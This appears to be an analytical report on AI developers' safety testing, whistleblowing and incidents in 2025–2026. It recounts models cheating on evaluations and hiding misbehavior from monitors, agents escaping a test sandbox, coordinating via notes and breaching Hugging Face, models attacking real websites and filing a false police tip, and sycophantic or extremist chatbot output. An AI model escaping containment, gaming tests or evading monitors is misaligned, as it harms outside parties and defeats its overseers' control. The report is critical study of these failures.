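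In April 2025 the *Financial Times* cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had received six months of testing, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker.

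Eight sources is a good number for a story like this, and people who ran the tests know how many days they had. They are less reliable judges of whether the tests were good enough, since most specialists would like more time. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, which is a concrete reason for concern.

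### How long outside testers get

Figures for outside testers are easier to check because developers and testers often publish them. The table draws on miclchen's compilation. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio specializes in biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
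|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | A week at most |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
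| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model did much of the research for this compilation and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. Many models are missing because nobody published a figure, but the available figures do not show a steady decline at OpenAI. METR had at least twice as long to test o3 as it had to test GPT-4.5 two months earlier, and o3 was one of the models the *Financial Times* sources were complaining about. Either METR got more time than other testers, or the "days" those sources described applied to only part of the work. Outside testers generally had less time with Anthropic's models than with OpenAI's, although Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution.

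Outside testers had even less access in the past. A 2024 blog post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers still decide what access to give, and that it rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of severe risks. Only GPT-5 came close, as METR first received a version of it four weeks before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that in a short period testers can try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses. But a longer period may delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that testers spend weeks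 on a version the public never uses.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that the experiments it needed would take too long. It had received a first version 12 days before the launch and a second version two days later. Its decision is better evidence that testing time was too short than a count of days, because a specialist said it needed more time to answer a particular question. Anthropic disclosed the decision in its system card, but released the model without the assessment.

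Another week of the same tests would not have resolved the ambiguity in METR's (2026) results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also pointed out that no test of this kind can show whether a model has learned to evade a company's monitoring. Finding that out takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

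### Terms of access

METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the staff were checking for trade secrets and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR better terms for a study of the AI agents they used internally in February and March 2026. METR saw their most capable internal models and could publish without the companies' approval. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

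However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could have left the study silently, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company did. To protect its working relationships, METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. METR's openness about these limits makes its published findings more credible, but readers can infer very little from a company's absence from the criticism.

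In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, it announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for talking to employees, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Under these protocols, assessors could ask employees directly whether a test had been rushed.

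The public usually learns about tests from the system card, which developers sometimes publish late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the release began on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has the same date and includes evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research. A card published on launch day helps customers decide how to use a model, but it comes too late for outsiders to argue against the release.

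### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

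The sources gave two technical reasons. Trial-and-error training rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model finds more ways to pass by cheating. The most advanced models have also shown less of their reasoning, or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI did release, partly support this. METR reported both cheating and attempts to conceal misbehavior.

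Mills does not name the sources, and some are from outside the two companies, so readers cannot tell how many had seen the test results themselves. Two dozen sources also cannot establish what "many" employees think. If only 5 percent of a company's 4,000 employees held this view, a reporter could still easily find sources among those 200 people. The article is good evidence that a serious debate was taking place, but readers can learn little from it about which side most of the staff were on.

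In their replies to Mills, neither company disputed that there was a debate. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and six days later Amodei announced the pause in general releases. The company may have decided on the pause before the article appeared, but the announcement makes the sources' account of Anthropic more believable.

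Some of the people Mills interviewed want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic objected that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and it has a point. Most outside testing happens because a release is coming, so an unreleased model might never be tested independently. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) also reports Chan's view that published evaluations may not reflect how developers use their models internally. Chan is an outsider and was drawing partly on the companies' disclosures about their own incidents.

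### Resignations and letters

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had worked there for four months, after an earlier job at OpenAI, and left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. By leaving, he gave up his reason to raise the company's value, which matters because skeptics often suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI are advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however.

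Coxon's resignation attracted a lot of attention, but it provides little evidence about how Anthropic handled particular risks. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He also had only four months to see how the company makes such decisions.

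Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) quotes both in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

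Anthropic evidently lets its staff say alarming things in public, but this is weak evidence that it tolerates dissent, because Amodei says similar things himself. Stronger evidence would be its tolerating an engineer who said that a model due out the following week was not ready.

The largest staff letter of 2026 is not really dissent either, since company leaders signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatures in July and more than 1,300 by September, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is strong evidence that concern about speed extends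 from junior staff to senior leaders, but it doesn't show that any employee took a risk by signing.

In another 2026 letter, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, not the safety of a release.

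The number of departures is a poor measure of dissent, because people leave for many reasons. One of several researchers who left AI companies in February 2026 quit Anthropic partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Those who leave in protest may also join a competitor. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, and he signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee.

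Staff at leading AI companies were already alarmed in March 2024, when a report commissioned by the US government described serious concern among them. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of the report as saying that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". Some of that alarm may have been premature, since the models of that time now look weak and the disasters people feared did not happen. But staff in 2026 are also reacting to incidents nobody could cite in 2024, in which models broke out of test environments and attacked other companies.

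### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. Wang was a program manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

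The three fired researchers published a letter on 8 October denying misconduct, addressed to bodies that included OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the abrupt firings were making former colleagues "afraid to speak", and they worried that OpenAI might use the case to end or restrict METR's work.

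Their accounts differ from the company's. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations, and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said publicly that the decision followed "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

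All three gave their names and know firsthand what OpenAI told them, but they have their reputations to defend. OpenAI has seen the full evidence but has not published it, perhaps partly for legal or privacy reasons. Outsiders cannot settle who is right. One of the researchers' fears has not come true so far, since OpenAI invited in METR and other organizations less than six weeks later.

The firings could discourage reporting even if they were justified. Employees who know only that three safety researchers lost their jobs after an unspecified breach can't be sure how to avoid the same breach, so they may decide to tell outside testers as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor, without revealing anything about the three researchers.

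### The price of objecting

Shares make it expensive for employees to leave, as they did for Coxon, and awkward to complain. A bad story just before a public offering could reduce the value of their colleagues' holdings as well as their own. Until 2024, OpenAI put more direct pressure on departing staff, who had to promise not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. After reporters revealed the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the requirement.

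Whistleblower law protects only some kinds of disclosure. Since January 2026, California has protected employees responsible for managing severe AI risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list newspapers or outside testers among the recipients it covers, so an employee could be protected for warning the state's attorney general about a model but have little protection for giving METR the same information.

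Even very senior people may not trust internal channels for raising concerns. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo two years earlier accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it to the independent board members but not to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Because Sutskever testified under oath, his account carries more weight than an anonymous interview. But much of his material came secondhand from another executive, and a law firm that reviewed the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023 concluded that concerns about product safety did not cause the removal.

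OpenAI shows some signs of the reporting and learning that high-reliability theory predicts. METR was reassured that the company's monitoring had caught its models misbehaving and that staff had shared the incidents with outsiders. OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and in September it pulled a planned release of GPT-6.1.

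The firings fit Sagan's prediction that fear and loyalty will keep bad news from spreading, but only if the researchers' account is correct. Staff's use of anonymity fits the prediction better. They sign general warnings about AI, which their leaders often share, but usually ask reporters not to name them when they complain about rushed tests or a particular company's unreleased models.

*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a 2023 post that applied high-reliability theory to AI companies, expected employees who did not believe in the risks to get around safety procedures or leave for a company with fewer of them. The employees who have spoken publicly since then tend to think instead that their companies are too reckless. But engineers who find the safety tests a nuisance have no reason to call a reporter, so they could be common without outsiders hearing from them.

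Someone outside the companies could reach both groups with an anonymous survey. The questions could cover how many days testers had for the last release, whether they had wanted to delay it, whom they told and what happened next. Repeating the survey after each major release would show whether testing time was shrinking and whether people who had objected once were willing to do it again.

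## What developers report about accidents and delayed releases

When an AI company has an accident that outsiders notice, it usually publishes an explanation. The explanation may include dates and internal decisions that no reporter could have obtained, but the company chooses what to leave out. Readers can still ask the same questions about every accident: which parts interacted, how much time there was to stop it, who knew about the problem and when, whether a schedule contributed, and what changed afterward.

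### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

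OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, but the coupling was loose because OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day.

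Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and the company's launch tests did not check for it. The standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

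Users' approval was a poor check for flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. It had helped train the model to flatter, and OpenAI was then persuaded by it to release the model, so the training and the test shared the same weakness. The case also closely fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because the company could count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and user preferences but had no measure of a tester's unease.

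OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, so the pressure to launch apparently came from popularity instead. The testers could voice their doubts but could not stop the launch, unlike the sailor who could abort a landing on an aircraft carrier. OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to block future launches over behavior problems even when metrics are good. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, found the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

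### xAI's repeated trouble with Grok

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, had two similar accidents within two months. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said in a public statement that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorization and bypassed the company's review. It promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

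On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI explained four days later that an update to the software around the model had restored old instructions. Some of them told the bot to be engaging and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it echoed users who posted extremist views. The instructions were active for about 16 hours.

The old instructions and the extremist posts combined in a way nobody had planned, but xAI could have switched the bot off within minutes. A team watching day and night should have noticed much sooner, so the monitoring xAI had promised in May was either missing or too slow. The launch of xAI's next model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts may have distracted staff, though xAI did not give it as a cause.

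The second accident supports Sagan's view that organizations learn poorly from their mistakes, because it happened after xAI had publicly promised to prevent accidents like the first. High-reliability theorists could reply that xAI had few of the habits they recommend. That is probably true, but it makes their theory hard to test on xAI.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking skill at OpenAI broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

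| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left one another notes on a shared server and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the server | On-call staff received an alert, traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the break-in, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing |
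| 8 to 13 July | Got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19 to 21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Detected it, began stopping the tests, and told Hugging Face and then the public |

By 5 July, people at OpenAI already knew the most important facts. One team had seen the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who answered the alert on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. But OpenAI writes that on 5 July the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

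The missed warning in May also affected the model used by the agents that broke out in July. That model had trained during the weeks when the notes and the internet access were available. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training sometimes rewarded the cheating. A model can therefore learn bad behavior from a fault that staff leave in its training environment.

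OpenAI had more than six weeks to act between the internal team's observation and the break-in at Hugging Face, and it would have lost little beyond the results by stopping a test. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. Because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, they may have taken an alert about suspicious network activity as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI does not mention a deadline in any of its accounts. Testing resumed only two days after responders discovered a serious break-in, but this alone does not show that anyone felt pressed for time.

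OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that protect its public models to measure how dangerous the models could be. It also did not monitor the models' reasoning during these tests, although it did so on many training runs. Running this safety test caused the harm, much as the bomber over Thule endangered the warning system it was there to support.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion there, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had found the earlier break-in on its own server on 5 July but did not detect the agents' later activity until 19 July.

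OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the monitoring had rated the 27 June alert that severe, the on-call staff would have needed to confirm it was false to continue.

The new rule addresses a complaint in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which argues that competition forces people who urge caution to prove that there is a danger. The paper cites the Hugging Face incident when discussing false confidence from past success, but the timeline better fits another mechanism it describes, which Vaughan called "structural secrecy", in which an ordinary division of labor keeps information from the people who need it. OpenAI's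 leaders could have missed the message board this way even if no one hid it.

### Anthropic's models on real systems

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents from a much wider search. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same partner had built all the tests involved.

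The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Someone had configured the environment wrongly, and neither organization caught the error before the tests ran. The error removed the barrier between Claude and the internet. Claude also had a reason not to be careful, because it had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, where an attack would have hurt nobody.

The false instruction only partly explains the incidents. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Better configuration would have prevented these incidents, but it would not have changed how the model behaves when it reaches a real system by accident.

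Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that checks whether a model is probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This response is faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule because the task stops before anyone has to decide. Anthropic also found other configuration errors that models had used, none of which had compromised an outside system.

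On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported a different group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and the Business Times covered the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic emphasized that little harm had resulted, while the police emphasized how long a false lead in a murder case had gone unnoticed. These are the two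 ways of describing a near miss that Tinsley and Dillon distinguished.

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and version 4.5 was far from the frontier by July 2026. Safety frameworks concentrate on the most capable models and the most severe dangers, so developers following them would not normally watch for a small model filling in a police form. Studying small errors, as high-reliability organizations do, might have caught it. Anthropic had no urgent decision to make in July because it did not know what had happened, and nothing in the known facts suggests that a launch date was responsible.

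### How the accidents fit the two theories

People had time to act in all four sets of accidents. xAI had hours, and OpenAI had weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Because they had this time, none of these cases fully qualifies as what Perrow calls a normal accident. The GPT-4o update and the message board do show the complexity he describes, since harmless changes in the first case and separate agents in the second combined in ways that surprised their makers.

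High-reliability theorists can reasonably say that better organization would have prevented each of these accidents. Someone could have blocked the GPT-4o launch, told OpenAI's security leaders about the message board or checked the partner's network settings. The evidence that companies will organize themselves this way is less encouraging. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to give more weight to warnings that did not show up in its metrics, but the promise covered launches, and fourteen months later an early warning about a research model again failed to change a decision. The nuclear commands also tended to fix only the fault that caused the last false alarm.

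The companies' accounts show less evidence of production pressure than the insiders' complaints about rushed testing do. Companies may leave it out because it is embarrassing, or it may have played little part. The GPT-4o case is the only one in which a company admits that it gave a commercial measure more weight than a doubt.

### Restricted releases

Restraint is better evidence of a company's priorities when it loses the company money. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It therefore gave up about two months of general sales of its best model.

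The danger was real. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. But the restriction had commercial benefits. Calling a model too powerful to sell freely advertises it, and Glasswing introduced the model to organizations that might later become large customers. The public facts are equally consistent with marketing being one reason for the restriction and with it being only a side effect.

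OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model on 7 August and told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. The delay lasted some weeks. After the release, only a small group that included the US government had full access to Astra's hacking abilities at first (Fortune, 2026).

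The company used the time to improve Astra's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other filters to catch the requests Astra fails to refuse. In another test, based on the hardest tasks from the July accident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI designed that test after the accident, so it is weaker evidence about dangers the company has not yet met.

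The delay does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much commercially. Astra came out in early September and did well enough that Anthropic considered a release to counter its momentum. But OpenAI could not have known this in August, and a rival might have launched first.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which OpenAI suspected Astra had reached.

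OpenAI's reason for stopping matters for the two theories, because learning from an accident is different from obeying a rule written in advance. In August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training systems. The accident and a rule written in advance probably both contributed, and OpenAI at least learned from the accident where its systems were weak.

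On 26 August OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. Two days later it restarted the large run it had paused, saying that new safety requirements were in place. Those requirements did not prevent another escape. OpenAI disclosed it about four weeks later and paused training for the second time in three months, as Gioino reports.

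OpenAI says the changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research but has not given a total. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use. This addition is more persuasive than a two-week pause, because the company must supply the extra computing power for as long as the rule lasts and cannot recover it by working faster later.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) quotes no figure either, but reports Altman's view that the shift toward safety would have a cost and would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. That confidence is also commercially valuable. A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers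 to its $200 plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity. Slower research would have freed some computers for customers. That might help explain the company's talk of slowing down in September, but not the August pause, which came before Astra's release.

Amodei said Anthropic's delay did not follow a particular accident. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He added that the company would wait longer if necessary, Lotz reports. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from making models more capable to alignment projects. If they stayed there only for the six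 weeks of the delay, that would be about 12 years of one person's work.

Anthropic kept its current models on sale when it paused general releases. It had launched the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and it announced the pause three weeks later. A pause does the least commercial harm soon after a launch, but the harm will grow if a rival releases a better model before Anthropic is ready to respond.

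*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped after the announcement, and that the company was facing growing criticism from safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The rise in the share price does not prove that Amodei acted for the shareholders. Investors may have expected something worse, or taken the delay as a sign of how strong the next model would be. But because the delay did not immediately cost shareholders money, it is weak evidence of what the company would do if restraint made its shares fall.

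Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one group of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public claim if it were false. Both points are reasonable, but the move of 100 people is harder to explain if this was just a normal gap between runs.

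In October, Anthropic decided to suspend live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This probably cost less money than any of these delays, but it made the tests less realistic, because an offline test cannot fully show how a model will treat a real website, where Claude had misbehaved. The company also had a commercial reason to avoid another false police tip, since it was about to sell shares to the public.

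### What continued inside the companies

In most of these cases of restraint, developers withheld a model from customers or delayed a later one. They put fewer limits on what their own staff could do with existing models.

| Act of restraint in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, April | General sale | Use by selected organizations |
| OpenAI's pause, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Smaller training runs, and some Astra work under stricter controls |
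| Anthropic's suspension of internet access, October | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Offline evaluations |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Pre-training of the next model, and general release of new advanced models | Sale of current models, and research use of new ones after a 14-day wait |

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best-documented case of continued internal use. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be critically dangerous, it required monitoring whenever staff ran Astra with tools, which implies that staff were still using it. A significant number of Astra projects stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. These measures restricted internal use, but OpenAI was still learning from a model that was not yet available to the public.

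OpenAI fully withdrew the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The company deactivated and encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. OpenAI had never planned to sell the model, so withdrawing it hurt research rather than revenue.

Anthropic's 14-day rule allows research use of a new model to begin even if the company is holding back its general release. This is useful because safety researchers need to study the models that worry them, and developers can use a model to find flaws in their own defenses. But the accidents of 2026 happened inside companies, in tests with safeguards turned off, so a pause in public releases would not have prevented any of the hacking incidents.

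A developer also loses less from delaying a release if its staff keep using the model, because a model that writes code and helps with research is valuable to the developer before anyone buys it. A company that holds back a model for two months while its engineers use it loses sales but may gain ground on rivals who have nothing as good. To judge how much the company gave up, readers would need to know how staff used the model during the delay.

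### Accidents and pauses in the companies' own words

Outsiders saw evidence of several of these accidents before the companies explained them. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery, X's users read Grok's posts, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Outsiders don't see accidents that stay inside a company, so the public list probably overrepresents those with effects outside it. To its credit, OpenAI also disclosed an episode in May in which agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials, although it found no link to the July intrusion.

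A company that wants to disclose every incident may still fail to find some of them. Anthropic had to rely on automated searches because nobody can read 481 million transcripts. Gioino reports that Chan told reporters the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records from the Hugging Face incident were "super, super unreliable". If Anthropic's tools had similar weaknesses, the four incidents it found are a minimum.

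Companies also choose when to reveal what they know. In its first account of the Hugging Face incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the warnings of May and June. It disclosed those warnings five weeks later. Its blog post concedes that early signals "should have triggered" an earlier response, while its technical report, published the same day, says they "could have". Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week, so the difference in wording could matter legally.

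The technical report also leaves out much of what would help decide between the two theories. It states that an on-call team let the test continue on 27 June. But OpenAI is separately reviewing how its staff responded to the warnings, so the report doesn't cover what the team knew about the events in May, whom it consulted or whether anyone objected.

OpenAI's most reassuring claim is that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation, OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behavior seen in this incident, so the monitor should be good at detecting it. That doesn't show that it would catch the next incident, and the second escape in September is a reason to doubt that it would.

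A dated correction can make a company's account more trustworthy. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that it preserves a record of what the company knew and when, whereas a silent edit destroys that record. OpenAI dated its July updates. Outside investigators provide a stronger check. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's technical findings, and METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the models' behavior. Anthropic also engaged METR to investigate its hacking incidents. Discussing Anthropic's safety policy in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny*, Nordqvist (2026) observes that publishing a judgment opens it to scrutiny but does not independently validate it.

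Pauses are harder to check than accidents, because a training run that has not started has no victims or customers who could report it. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could confirm whether Anthropic had planned a run for November, how it used the computers during the pause, and whether the 100 employees stayed on alignment work after January.

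## How far the nuclear evidence applies to AI companies

### The argument from analogy

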